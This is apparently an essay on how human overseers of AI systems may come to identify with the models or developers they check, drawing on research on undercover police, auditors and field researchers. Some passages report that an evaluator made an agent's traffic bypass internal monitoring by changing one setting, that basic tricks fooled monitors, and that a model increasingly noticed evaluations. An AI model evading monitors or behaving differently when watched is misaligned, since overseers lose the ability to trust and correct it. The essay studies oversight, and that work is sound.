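# Preventing Human Overseers of AI Systems from Coming to Identify with Them

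## Who oversees AI systems, and what identifying with them would mean

An overseer of an AI system is a person whose job is to check the system or the company that develops it, or to judge what people owe to the system. Companies that build the most capable models employ overseers, and outside organisations send in others. An overseer may work with one family of models for years, reading their output every day, learning how the models tend to behave and getting to know the engineers who train them. Undercover police, field researchers, auditors and bank examiners also watch others closely for long periods, and all of these professions have worried that their members will come to side with those they watch. Whether this happens to overseers of AI is an open question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from those older professions.

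Social psychologists say that a person identifies with another party when they come to define themselves partly through it. Its successes and interests then feel like their own, and criticism of it feels like criticism of them.

### Four kinds of overseer

A monitor reviews records of what an AI system did and decides which ones someone else needs to see. Software does most of the reading. OpenAI runs one AI model over the logs of its internal coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own), and people look at what that model flags. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that in five months the system covered tens of millions of these logs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or six or seven a day. Many of the alerts are drills in which OpenAI's own staff provoked the behaviour on purpose, and no real conversation set off the highest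 level. A monitor might open a flagged log in which an agent has rewritten a command in an odd encoding, work out whether it was trying to get around a restriction or had just written the command clumsily, and then close the case or pass it on.

Those staff are red-teamers, people who test an AI system by acting as a malicious or manipulative user. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) break the job into steps in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*: take on the persona of an adversary, invent a plan the adversary might use, and judge the output for harm. A red-teamer who plays a sex trafficker may spend the morning reading about how traffickers operate, the afternoon coaxing the model into helping one, and the last hour grading the model's output. On another day, the red-teamer may play an innocent user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

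An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such stay. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee discovered, among other things, that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitoring skipped it. Finding such a flaw takes a day of reading internal code, trying things on the running system and asking the people who built it why they built it that way. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company's offices in October 2026.

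Model-welfare staff study whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and recommend how to treat these systems. A staff member might spend a day offering a model pairs of tasks and noting which it picks, reading conversations in which users abused it, and drafting advice on whether it should be able to end such conversations, as some Anthropic models already can. Because their job includes speaking up for the system when there are grounds to, excessive sympathy is harder to spot in them than in a monitor, who mainly looks for misconduct.

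### Independence and objectivity

Most monitors and model-welfare staff, and many red-teamers, are paid by the company whose systems they check. By an auditor's standards they are not independent of it, though they may still judge fairly. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair unbiased work, and objectivity as an unbiased mental attitude. Independence depends on a person's situation, such as who pays them and who can dismiss them. It matters mainly because it protects objectivity, which in practice means judging evidence the same way whoever benefits.

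Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need and specifies that they should hold no equity in the company they assess. This financial rule would not catch an evaluator who owns no shares but has come to feel that the company's good name is partly their own. Because outsiders cannot inspect anyone's state of mind, accountants also ask for independence in appearance. According to *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, an auditor must be independent and also look independent to an impartial observer.

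### What identification is

The standard account comes from social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Tajfel held that part of a person's self-image comes from knowing that they belong to certain groups, and from the value and emotion they attach to belonging. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) reviews several decades of work on this idea in workplaces and reduces its core to three statements: I am A, I value A, I have feelings about A. People who identify with a group usually take on its goals and beliefs too, though not always. The paper deliberately leaves behaviour out of the core and treats it as a probable result. This matters for oversight because an overseer can identify strongly with a company and still file an honest report on it. Evidence of identification is therefore a reason to check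 someone's judgements, but not proof that they were wrong.

Identification also differs from approval. An employee who is merely committed to an organisation likes it but regards it as separate from themselves, while one who identifies with it takes its successes and failures personally. For example, when the press attacked the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey as inhumane, its employees felt angry and disappointed, according to a study that Ashforth and colleagues cite. Asking overseers whether a harsh news story about a model would hurt them is therefore probably more revealing than asking whether they think well of it.

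Psychologists can produce a shallow form of identification in a laboratory by telling volunteers that they belong to an arbitrary group, but it fades when the experiment ends. A deeper form also changes how people see themselves outside the situation, and long service would produce this form if it produced any. People can develop it through thought or feeling, or by behaving as members until membership becomes part of who they are. *Social identity theory and the organization*, by Ashforth, Mael and colleagues, lists conditions that encourage identification, including a distinctive and prestigious group and rivals who are constantly in view. The leading AI developers meet all of these conditions, which makes identification with them likely enough to be worth looking for but doesn't show that it occurs.

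Most employers benefit when workers identify with the firm, because identification is associated with effort, cooperation and low turnover. Too much of it has drawbacks, though. Ashforth and colleagues relay a warning that people who overidentify may trust fellow members automatically and see less need to step in when something looks questionable. These drawbacks are secondary in an ordinary job, but they matter more for an overseer, whose job is mostly to step in at such moments.

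### The system, the company and the character

An overseer can identify with the company, and here social identity theory applies largely as designed, because a company is a group that people can join. Embedded evaluators are a harder case, since they join it in every respect except being on the payroll. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. This argument is hard to rebut as a point about the appearance of independence, but it is weak evidence of identification. Friendships only create the opportunity to identify with a company, and METR's evaluator at Anthropic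 did report that basic tricks reliably fooled the company's monitors, a finding that presumably embarrassed Anthropic.

The theory is harder to apply to the AI system itself, because nobody is a member of a language model. It might still apply in two ways. First, people also define themselves through particular relationships, and a model that answers in a recognisable manner every day may resemble a partner closely enough for this to happen. Second, the overseer may identify with the small circle of people who "really know" the model, and defend the model as a way of defending the circle. In either case, the signs would include explaining away the model's failures as out of character or taking a rival model's better score personally. Neither mechanism has been demonstrated in overseers.

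Loyalty to the company and loyalty to the system can lead overseers to act in opposite ways. If a developer plans to retire a model, or to train away a trait that its testers find charming, an overseer who identifies with the company will tend to go along, while one who identifies with the model may resist. If the model does something disgraceful in public, the overseer loyal to the company has a motive to blame the model. A single questionnaire about how "close" an overseer feels would not distinguish between these two kinds of overseer.

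Red-teamers may also identify with the malicious character they play. Identity theory, a neighbouring body of work, deals with this kind of identification with a role, and the likely damage is different. Playing a harasser all week might lead red-teamers to adopt the character's attitudes (role absorption) or shift their sense of what is shocking, so that in June they give mild ratings to outputs that would have appalled them in January. It need not make them lenient towards the model or its maker.

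### Bribes, arguments and experience

An overseer can soften a verdict for reasons other than identification, most obviously money. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) separates a self-interest threat, in which a financial or other interest sways someone's judgement, from a familiarity threat, in which a long or close relationship leaves them too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of its work. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer may knowingly tone down a serious finding, and a ban on taking such jobs removes that motive. But an evaluator who identifies with the developer believes the toned-down version. Identification may not require a long relationship. Bauer found in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that it can threaten an auditor's objectivity even when the client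 is unfamiliar.

Identification also differs from persuasion. A model or an engineer may persuade a monitor that a suspicious command was harmless. If the argument was bad, a better one can correct that judgement, and the monitor's other judgements stay as they were. Identification affects whose arguments the monitor hears sympathetically, so it can bias the monitor's judgement in many cases where nobody argued anything.

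Identification is hardest to separate from learning. Someone who has watched a system behave well for two years may trust it more as a result, and an overseer who refused to update on that evidence would be doing the job badly. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators in place continuously so that they build up knowledge of one developer's systems, but they also warn that long proximity could put independence at risk. Nobody can therefore tell from length of service alone whether a favourable verdict reflects expertise or a loss of independence.

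### The same-evidence test

It can help to ask whether the overseer would reach the same verdict if the same evidence concerned an unfamiliar system. If so, the overseer has learned something, but has drifted if the verdict depends on which system it is and nothing in the evidence accounts for the difference.

"The same evidence" has to include the track record, as some invented numbers show. Say that 2% of past alerts about a familiar system turned out to be real trouble, against 10% for systems that are new to everyone. A log arrives of a kind that is five times as likely when there is real trouble as when there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by five:

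posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A log that is five times as likely under real trouble as without it raises the chance of trouble from 2% to about 9% for the familiar system, and from 10% to about 36% for the new one. A monitor who escalates the new system's log and closes the familiar one's may therefore be right. Drift would show up as a change in the factor of five. If the monitor treats the familiar system's log as only twice as likely under real trouble, because "it never means anything by that", the 9% becomes 4%, and no record of past behaviour justifies the discount. A fair test would give the monitor the whole file, including the system's history, under another system's name.

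The closest existing professional rule to the same-evidence test is IESBA's "reasonable and informed third party" test, under which accountants consider whether an impartial person who weighed the same facts would probably reach the same conclusions. In the same-evidence test, the overseer remains the judge but considers a different subject. This is an advantage because the field is so small that few informed people have no connection to the developers.

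Relying on a track record has weaknesses, some of them peculiar to AI. The record is partly the overseer's own work. If a monitor has wrongly closed alerts for a year, the 2% figure is too low, and the monitor's leniency can be mistaken for experience. Only an outside check on accuracy can correct this, such as planted test cases, which are records with a known right answer mixed into the normal work. AI systems also keep changing under the same name, so two years with "the same" model may cover several successive models, and good conduct by one is limited evidence about the next. Good conduct under observation is also weaker evidence than it would be in a bank, because an AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked in its reasoning that it might be undergoing an evaluation rose from 2% to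 over 20% during one stage of training. An overseer who is fond of such a system may be slow to discount its clean record accordingly.

Experienced overseers notice things they cannot write down, so their verdicts may differ from what the file alone supports even without bias. But this skill should make them quicker both to spot trouble and to dismiss false alarms. If the unexplained part of an overseer's judgement always favours the system, skill is a poor explanation for it.

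This matters most where the evidence is ambiguous, because a plain violation leaves little room for sympathy. Ambiguity is common in embedded work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, says that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations. Two honest evaluators could disagree about such evidence, and outside readers would have no way to tell whether loyalty had played a part.

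### What researchers have measured so far

No study appears to follow AI overseers over time and measure whether they come to identify with the systems or companies they check. The studies that follow people over time concern ordinary users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers adjusted how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions raised reliance by 8.6 percentage points and self-disclosure by 6.7, and attachment grew even as the conversations became less enjoyable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also tracks attachment and withdrawal in people who use AI companions. These results make it credible that repeated contact alone can make people attached to a system they no longer much like. They are weak evidence about a monitor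 who is paid to check logs for misbehaviour and may never exchange a word with the model. Attachment also differs from identification, since people can miss something without defining themselves through it.

Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research into psychological effects of any kind on red-teamers. To understand what regularly breaking rules for a good cause might do to a person, they looked at undercover policing, where officers sometimes suffer a "loss of self".

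## What long undercover assignments do to police officers

Undercover police offer dramatic examples of role absorption. In a deep undercover assignment, which can last for years, an officer takes a new name, carries false papers, changes appearance, sees little of family and colleagues, and befriends members of a criminal or political group to collect evidence against them. If playing a part for work can change a person's loyalties, we should see it in these officers.

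There is little research on these officers. Moretti, Cavagnis and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers*, searched four databases and found only six studies that met their criteria, the earliest from 1986. Most of the six relied on volunteers or on whichever officers the researchers could reach. The studies deal mainly with mental health, and only some of them discuss loyalty to the targets, which matters more for oversight.

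### How the part takes hold

Officers build a false identity partly from their own traits, because they have to keep it up all day. According to the psychologist David Canter's essay *Undercover Pressures* (Social Science Space, 2013), the police psychologist Laurence Miller has pointed out that this makes it harder to tell the part from the person. Officers can also lose track of the difference when they model the part on someone else. For *An Exploration of Well-being in Former Covert and Undercover Police Officers* (2020), Curran interviewed five former British officers, one of whom had posed as a drug addict and modelled the part on a bully he had known. He came to believe that he was an addict, and police who took him for one confronted him aggressively in the street. He told Curran that he no longer knew who he was. Another officer, by contrast, could switch her persona off at will.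 She called it "Lucy" and treated any worry she felt on the job as Lucy's.

Isolation takes away the people who might remind an officer of life outside the assignment. The most detailed evidence comes from *Stress in Undercover Policing* (Farkas, 1986), a chapter of Reese and Goldstein's *Psychological Services for Law Enforcement*. It surveyed 82 current and former undercover officers in Honolulu, nearly everyone the department had used in that role between 1969 and 1981. Their assignments had lasted from one to 48 months and averaged 13. A third had largely lost contact with family and friends, and a third found it very stressful that they could not talk about their work. Being unable to talk about work accounted for 48% of the variation in the severity of officers' symptoms during the assignment, far more than any other factor in the analysis.

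Honolulu's police department was unusual in sending some recruits undercover without training them at police school first, so that they would not pick up police language and mannerisms. Only 7% of the sample had attended the school beforehand. Many had barely worked as police officers before going undercover, so they had less of a professional identity to hold on to than an experienced detective would.

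Playing the role also brings daily rewards. A convincing performance wins the targets' trust and keeps the officer safe, and the life can be pleasant. One officer admitted to Canter that he had quite enjoyed living as a prosperous criminal, with an expensive apartment and car paid for by taxpayers. Such rewards can also make the role hard to leave. *Losing Yourself in the Job* (Hilton, 2007), an article by a retired special agent, describes an officer who began by imitating a drug addict and ended up with real needle tracks on his arms. Drug dependence is enough to explain that case, whether or not he had come to identify with the role.

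A false identity sometimes reappears when the officer no longer needs it. According to HuffPost's *Sleeping With the Enemy?*, Michel Girodo and two colleagues at the University of Ottawa began studying this because of Clifton James, who impersonated General Montgomery for British intelligence in the Second World War and complained that the "Monty" personality kept returning after the operation. *And now I don't know who I am* (Curran, 2018) reports that Girodo's team found more reappearances among agents who had changed their physical appearance, had rehearsed the part in their minds, or were already prone to dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings).

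Officers also get to know their targets well. In Honolulu, 16% of officers said they had frequently formed friendships or loyalties with people engaged in crime, and another 39% said they had occasionally done so. Farkas also summarises an FBI study based on interviews with 76 experienced undercover agents, whose reactions included sympathy for their targets' views and changed attitudes towards certain laws.

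Such sympathy is hard to interpret. One of Curran's interviewees came to sympathise with the people he was manipulating and was at odds with his colleagues. He had supported drug prohibition but came to think that his work had harmed vulnerable users. He described his method as "weaponising empathy", since he had to understand his targets' motives in order to deceive them. He may have come to identify with them, but he may also have learned from watching the effects of drug policing at close range. Curran's interviewees also felt guilty about parents and drug users who seemed vulnerable, but much less so about people who used extreme violence. Officers who simply identified with whoever was near them would presumably not make that distinction.

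Weak contact with supervisors seems to make ties to targets stronger. Honolulu officers who reported closer relationships with criminals were somewhat more likely to say that promised backup was inadequate (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and that superiors had not made their expectations clear (0.23). The correlations are small, and the cause could run the other way, since an officer who has drifted towards the targets may remember supervisors less kindly. But the addict's case fits this pattern. Curran thinks a cover officer, the handler responsible for an undercover officer's daily welfare, might have helped him hold on to his police identity if the system had worked.

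Leaving undercover work is difficult too. In Honolulu, 42% had trouble moving to another post. Michigan State Police's *The Ultimate Role Conflict* (1990) concluded from observation, interviews and a survey that the return to ordinary, closely supervised duty seemed to cause more distress than any other transition. The criminologists Mark Pogrebin and Eric Poole heard similar accounts in 1993 from 20 current and 20 former undercover officers in three federal agencies and eight Denver-area police departments. The officers had spent between one and seven years undercover. According to Moretti and colleagues' summary of the two-hour interviews, some officers could not resume their conventional identity off duty, and two former officers struggled with the loss of autonomy when they returned to ordinary duty. Unstructured interviews are good for finding such experiences but cannot establish how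 common they are.

### Does time undercover make it worse?

Farkas found that officers with longer undercover assignments had slightly less severe symptoms, although Canter's essay cites Farkas as finding that longer assignments do more damage. Assignment length accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and the difference may have arisen because officers who coped badly probably came out early. Psychological problems seem to start early in an assignment. Just over half of the sample said they had developed them, on average about five months in, and the most common answer was two months.

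The evidence that more exposure does harm comes from *Drug Corruption in Undercover Agents* (Girodo, 1991), which found that agents who had done more undercover work had more drug and alcohol abuse and more disciplinary problems. According to Canter, these were federal agents, and Girodo counted their assignments. This finding does not quite conflict with Farkas's, because Farkas measured distress against months in one assignment, whereas Girodo measured misconduct against repeated assignments, each of which meant another false identity and another return from undercover work.

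Girodo also found that the risk of corruption was higher in agents with poor impulse control, neuroticism or a desire for new sensations, and lower in those with a disciplined self-image. This complicates the link with experience, because sensation-seekers may both volunteer for more assignments and drink more. The correlation would then appear even if undercover work had no effect on anyone. Following the same agents from before their first assignment would help settle the matter, but Girodo did not do this.

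### During the assignment and afterwards

Farkas asked officers to rate 21 symptoms before, during and after the assignment. The table gives the percentage who had each one "often" or "always".

| Symptom | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive suspicion | 15.2 | 44.0 | 19.5 |
| Nervous tension | 13.3 | 39.0 | 9.6 |
| Feeling that one's self is "unreal" | 7.7 | 21.2 | 2.8 |
| Loneliness or isolation | 19.4 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

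Feeling unreal, the symptom closest to a loss of self, became almost three times as common and then nearly disappeared, but loneliness persisted. Most of these officers were recalling their state of mind from years earlier, so the figures, especially those in the "before" column, may be inaccurate.

In another 1991 study, Girodo gave standard symptom questionnaires to three groups of agents. By his criteria, 8% of the 60 who had finished training but had no assignment yet needed psychiatric help, as did 26% of the 35 in the middle of an operation and 17% of the 60 who had recently returned. This pattern resembles Farkas's, with distress highest during the operation and lower afterwards.

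The largest study found a different pattern. In 2008, the industrial psychologist Kevin Love and colleagues used a checklist of 54 symptoms to compare 254 current undercover officers, 239 former ones and 578 officers who had never worked undercover. According to Moretti and colleagues, current officers had the fewest symptoms and former officers the most, including more depression, marital stress and drug use. The harm may appear late. But the three groups contained different people, so there are other possible explanations. Departments may pick unusually robust officers for undercover work, officers who want to keep the job may play down their problems, and those who leave because they are struggling are then counted as "former".

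Some of the people in the group of current officers were probably supervising undercover work when they answered. The group's figures probably come from the Michigan State Police survey of 1990, which Love ran. That survey also received 254 completed questionnaires, 78 of them from supervisors, and two members of the committee behind it, James Tolsma and Gary Kaufmann, later co-authored the 2008 paper.

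Only one of these studies followed officers for long after their assignments ended. *Undercover Policing* (Macleod, 1995) describes 37 New Zealand officers chosen at random from the national programme. Macleod, a psychiatrist, served as the programme's outside mental health professional from 1985 to 1991. The person in that post helped to select and train the officers and checked on them every few months while they were deployed. Within days of finishing an assignment, each officer had a psychiatric assessment, followed by individual and group debriefing. Officers were reviewed after six months, one year and two years, with treatment for anyone who needed it.

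Of the 37 officers, 59% had no difficulty returning and 24% needed counselling but recovered with minor difficulties. The other six (16%) had major problems. One had post-traumatic stress disorder, one had major depression, and four struggled to regain their old police identity and way of life. Some problems appeared more than six months after the operation, so a single exit interview would have missed them. The officers who most needed help were often the most reluctant to seek it. However, 60% thought the experience had done them good.

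Macleod used no psychological tests, had no comparison group, and was partly judging the results of his own care. But he knew these officers better than he could have from a one-off survey. At the end, all of them acknowledged that they had betrayed their criminal friends, and he mostly saw relief, fatigue and sadness. The police nevertheless rated about two-thirds of the officers as successful or very successful.

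### Sympathy without disloyalty

These studies mostly measured distress, and a distressed officer may still be loyal. Anxiety about discovery is a reasonable response for officers living among people who might kill them. Over half of the Honolulu officers reported ties to criminals, but only 4% said such loyalty had frequently influenced how they did their duties, and 11% said it occasionally had. These percentages are probably too low, since answering yes meant admitting to misconduct, and current officers answered in person to a researcher working with the department.

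Farkas also checked disciplinary records, which do not depend on officers' candour. He matched 67 former undercover officers still in the department with 67 who had never worked undercover, by sex, age, race, marital status and date of joining. He then counted complaints from periods when both were on uniformed patrol. He had expected more violations from the undercover group but found no significant difference. If anything, fewer of the former undercover officers had a complaint of violent conduct upheld by the civilian police commission (7.5%, against 14.9% of the others).

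This result is limited because patrol records cannot show whether an officer once went easy on a drug dealer he liked, and because the comparison left out everyone who had quit. Farkas sent questionnaires to twelve officers who had quit, and the five who replied reported far more criminal activity while undercover than officers who had stayed did. Five people are too few to establish a rate, but a department that studies only its remaining officers will tend to miss the worst cases.

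The best-known counterexample to the idea that long immersion destroys loyalty is the FBI agent Joseph Pistone, who spent six years inside the Mafia as Donnie Brasco and helped convict 100 of its members. His case refutes the view of Robert Leuci, a New York narcotics detective, who told Farkas that an undercover officer's integrity inevitably erodes. But we can't infer from it how often officers stay loyal, because an agent who joined the Mafia would have brought no prosecutions and had no film made about him. Pistone's loyalty also doesn't mean he was indifferent to the people he helped convict. Macleod's officers felt they had betrayed friends, but most of them had done the job anyway.

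### The British inquiry

British police ran some of the longest and most intimate undercover deployments on record. Two units, the Special Demonstration Squad (1968–2008) and the National Public Order Intelligence Unit (1999–2011), sent officers to live as political activists for years at a time. Together they spied on more than 1,000 groups, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, a group critical of both units. A judge-led public inquiry is examining both units. In February 2026 Donna McLean testified that an officer who spied on socialist and antifascist groups from 2000 to 2005 had deceived her into a relationship and lived with her for two years. According to Curran's thesis, some officers fathered children while undercover, and 42 of the Special Demonstration Squad's 106 cover identities had belonged to dead children.

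These cases show that an officer can be extremely close to someone for years, even sharing a home, while lying to them about his name and purpose. It is much harder to establish what such officers felt, and the inquiry is not a psychological study. The inquiry was also shaped by deployments that had caused public outrage, so its cases are not a representative sample of undercover work.

Some officers became attached to their undercover identities. Curran's thesis recounts that Mike Chitty of the Special Demonstration Squad grew visibly bored in a desk job after his assignment ended and returned to his undercover identity. Others turned against the operation. Garden Court Chambers' *Sarah Hemingway instructed in Tranche 3 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* names Peter Francis, an undercover officer who became a whistle-blower, among those who gave evidence in late 2025.

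The Undercover Policing Inquiry's interim report (2023), which covers the squad's years up to 1982, found that spying on left-wing groups in that period was not justified and that the unit should have closed, according to The Independent. An officer who came to agree with the targets in those years would have been closer to the truth than his managers. A supervisor might see a whistle-blower as having changed sides, but a change of sympathy is poor evidence of lost objectivity unless someone also examines whether the facts justified it.

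### Selection, time limits and contact

Police forces have adopted or proposed several safeguards, mostly based on experience and opinion. The Michigan State Police report recommended psychological screening, realistic practice scenarios to select candidates, supervisors who had worked undercover themselves, and a transition period afterwards, for instance on patrol with a training officer. Girodo's results give some support to screening for impulsiveness and a disciplined self-image. However, Macleod's impression was that moderately narcissistic officers did better than those with little or no narcissism, so a force that rejected every awkward personality might lose good operatives.

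British policy gives each operative a cover officer and requires advanced undercover officers to have a psychological assessment every six months, as well as before and after an operation. Curran considers the policy adequate on paper, but notes that nobody knows how well it works in practice. Two of his interviewees who had sought formal support during their careers found it poor. Miller (2006), in *Undercover Policing*, recommends that psychologists also plan for the closing phase of an operation, when an officer has to break bonds with the targets.

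The evidence for fixed limits on time undercover is weaker than their popularity suggests. Curran calls the research on length of service inconclusive and would decide case by case how long an officer stays undercover. Farkas's results suggest that an officer can develop problems within months, long before a limit of several years would apply.

Apart from the question of the officer's loyalties, a deadline also protects against managers, as much as officers, becoming too invested in an operation to call it off. A South African psychologist who managed undercover officers told Canter that an operation needs clear goals and an end date from the start, and should stop on that date if it has not met the goals. Canter thinks the British investigation of Rachel Nickell's 1992 murder lacked these. An officer spent months feigning sexual interest in Colin Stagg to draw out a confession to a crime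 he had not committed, and by then so many people had invested in the operation that nobody wanted to end it. The officer later received a six-figure sum for the trauma.

### What applies to overseers of AI

Repetition is the clearest element that red-teaming shares with undercover work. A red-teamer who plays a manipulative user every day rehearses a harmful role and gets an immediate reward when the model complies. Private rehearsal was one of the conditions under which Girodo's agents found their false identities returning. But a red-teamer keeps their own name and face, works among colleagues who know it is an act, and can stop at the end of the workday. If role absorption occurs under these conditions, it is probably milder and slower than in an officer who lives undercover, but nobody has measured it.

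Overseers share some of the isolation of undercover officers. They often handle confidential or disturbing material that they can't discuss at home, and among the Honolulu officers, being unable to talk about the work was the strongest correlate of distress. Giving overseers someone who is cleared to listen would be an inexpensive precaution. How much it would help is uncertain, because 26% of the Honolulu officers also believed that their lives were in extreme danger, and secrecy about model outputs is easier to bear than secrecy combined with physical danger.

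The findings on sympathy probably apply best to embedded evaluators, who spend their days with engineers whose work they may have to criticise. Like undercover officers, they need to understand the people they are checking. The undercover studies suggest that many evaluators would come to like those people, and that a smaller number would let it affect their work. The comparison is looser for monitors and model-welfare staff, because they work with AI systems, while undercover officers befriend people they will later have to help send to prison.

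Danger and a full-time false identity are the most likely causes of undercover officers' most alarming symptoms, and overseers of AI systems face neither. Farkas's 44% for excessive suspicion and Macleod's 16% for major problems are therefore poor forecasts for people in an office. An embedded evaluator, whose hosts know why they are there, is closer to a researcher living openly in a community than to an undercover officer. *Undercover Law Enforcement Stress* (Faupel and Watson, 1988) drew on interviews with 28 undercover operatives in Georgia to compare their role with academic field research, in which researchers also spend long periods among the people they study but usually use their own names.

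## How field researchers lose critical distance, and why some defend closeness

Ethnographers are field researchers who study a group from within, then publish an account that the group may not like. Like embedded evaluators, they need the group's goodwill to learn anything, so they have a reason to stay on friendly terms with people they may have to criticise. They have argued about how close is too close since at least the 1950s.

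The old name for getting too close is "going native," which means losing all objectivity, becoming a full member of the community and perhaps abandoning the research. The phrase belongs to the language of colonial anthropology, and many researchers now find it offensive. O'Reilly, in *Key Concepts in Ethnography*, points out that the early anthropologists were more often too distant from the people they studied. They often relied on reports from missionaries and officials, and colonial administrations funded some of them directly, so their distance did not make them independent.

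### Questions that friendship rules out

In 1952 the sociologist S. M. Miller described a more ordinary problem, which he called over-rapport. *Field relations*, a chapter of Hammersley and Atkinson's textbook on ethnography, quotes his account at length. Miller had become friendly with the leaders of a local union branch he was studying, and they had told him delicate things about how the branch worked. Questioning their basic attitudes would now have caused serious conflict, so he dropped some of his most penetrating lines of inquiry. He couldn't easily become more distant, because the change would have made the leaders distrust him. The friendship also made it harder to get on with ordinary members. He suspected that the leaders had encouraged it to limit his criticism.

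Miller knew which questions he was dropping, so he may not have identified with the leaders. Hammersley and Atkinson describe a subtler danger, in which the researcher adopts the group's perspective and no longer sees anything in it to question. An embedded evaluator could have either problem, and the remedies differ. A contract that guarantees access would help an evaluator who, like Miller, keeps quiet for fear of losing it, but would do little for one who no longer thinks of the questions.

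Friendship can also make a subject harder to raise. Rao (2026), in *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies*, describes asking an unemployed man about his family's money when they first met, and he readily gave her figures. She then spent more than 60 hours with the family over three weeks, joining them at the zoo and a child's birthday party. When she interviewed him again about six months later, he turned his head away, gave short answers about his debts and asked whether that was all. Rao felt awkward too, because she now knew him and his wife. Her explanation is that people can tell a stranger embarrassing things because the stranger's opinion matters little to them. This is plausible, but he is only one man, and he may have been reluctant because he still had no full-time job. If Rao is right, an evaluator's first weeks at a company may be the best time to ask engineers about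 their failures.

The people under study can punish a researcher who tries to step back. The anthropologist Morris Freilich befriended a Mohawk steelworker in New York and then tried to go back to working openly as a researcher. When he jotted down a few words in company, the people he was with became hostile, and he needed days to regain their goodwill. An evaluator who has been chatting over lunch with an AI developer's staff may also hesitate to take out a notebook, even though a developer that has agreed to an evaluation can hardly object to one.

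### Degrees of involvement

Raymond Gold's 1958 classification sorts research roles by how much the researcher takes part in the life of the group being studied. It built on Buford Junker's work and on interviews with field workers. The table pairs each role with the overseer whose work most resembles it.

| Gold's role | What the researcher does | Closest overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete participant | Joins the group and hides the research | Red-teamer posing as an ordinary user |
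| Participant-as-observer | Takes part while everyone knows about the research | Embedded evaluator |
| Observer-as-participant | Makes brief, formal contact, such as one interview | Model-welfare staff member questioning a model |
| Complete observer | Watches without any contact | Monitor reading logs |

These roles lead to different mistakes. According to Hammersley and Atkinson, people in the first three risk over-rapport, whereas a complete observer is more likely to misunderstand what is going on because they cannot ask. A monitor who never talks to an agent's developers may therefore mistake a clumsy command for an attempt at evasion. But the monitor is a complete observer only of the AI system. At the company, the same person is a salaried colleague, and Gold's scale cannot show both relationships at once.

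Adler and Adler (2012), in *Tales from the Field*, look back on their 1987 scale of how far researchers join the groups they study. It runs from peripheral through active to complete membership, with no detached position, because they thought every researcher should become a member of some kind. In the 1970s they were peripheral members of a circle of drug smugglers and dealers, socialising and taking drugs with them but never dealing. Peter Adler later became an active member of a college basketball team in Tulsa, where he advised players and coaches and sat behind the bench at home games. The couple were complete members when they studied children's friendships in the town where they were raising their own children.

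By this standard, staff monitors and model-welfare staff are complete members of the company. An embedded evaluator is a peripheral member while inspecting the developer's safeguards and an active one when helping to repair them. Helping with repairs may create a new problem, since the evaluator will later have to judge their own work.

### Accusations of taking sides

Critics faulted Cusick's 1973 study of a high school for over-identifying with one group of students. They made a similar complaint about Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a celebrated study of English working-class boys who called themselves "the lads", scorned school and looked forward to manual work. Hammersley and Atkinson argue that Willis adopted the views of the twelve boys he mainly talked to and treated these boys as spokesmen for their class. Yet the obedient pupils whom the lads mocked as "ear'oles" were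 also working class.

O'Reilly doubts that over-rapport was the trouble. She thinks Willis's critical theory of society shaped the book more than his friendships did, and may even have given him some distance from the lads. Either explanation would account for his neglect of the other boys, so we can't tell from the book alone which is right. Similarly, an overseer who keeps clearing one company's models might be fond of the company or might believe that such models are generally safe. The overseer's verdicts on other companies' models would help show which.

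Researchers may also take a side for personal reasons. Maurice Stein, who studied workers at a gypsum plant and identified with its miners, later decided that he had been working out his own issues with authority. He had liked the miners' open hostility. If overseers are like Stein, some will arrive inclined towards a company or against it, and limiting how long they stay will not change that.

Alice Goffman's *On the Run* (2014) provoked a much angrier dispute. She had spent six years among young black men in Philadelphia who were avoiding the police, and critics questioned her accuracy and accused her of taking part in crimes. Au argues in *What a highly controversial ethnography says about tensions, problematizations and inequality* that her long stay turned her from an observer into a participant. At first she tried to fade into the background, but later she wept with the father of a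 friend who had died, hugged him, and reproached herself for it. She also urged a man named Mike to buy a suit for court. Au treats this as an example of a researcher changing events, but Mike ignored her and came in jeans and sneakers. The episode shows that Goffman cared about him, but it is weak evidence that she influenced him or that her judgement suffered.

Au takes these episodes from Goffman's own book, and Goffman would have seemed more detached if she had left them out. An employer that penalises overseers for admitting attachment will probably hear fewer admissions, even if the overseers are just as attached.

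These cases can't be used to estimate how common over-rapport is, because they became well known through critics finding fault with them. No one seems to have measured a rate. Doing so would be difficult because ethnographers usually work alone or in pairs, so there is rarely a second, independent account of the same events for comparison. AI companies can make this comparison more easily, since two monitors can judge the same log without consulting each other.

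### The case for closeness

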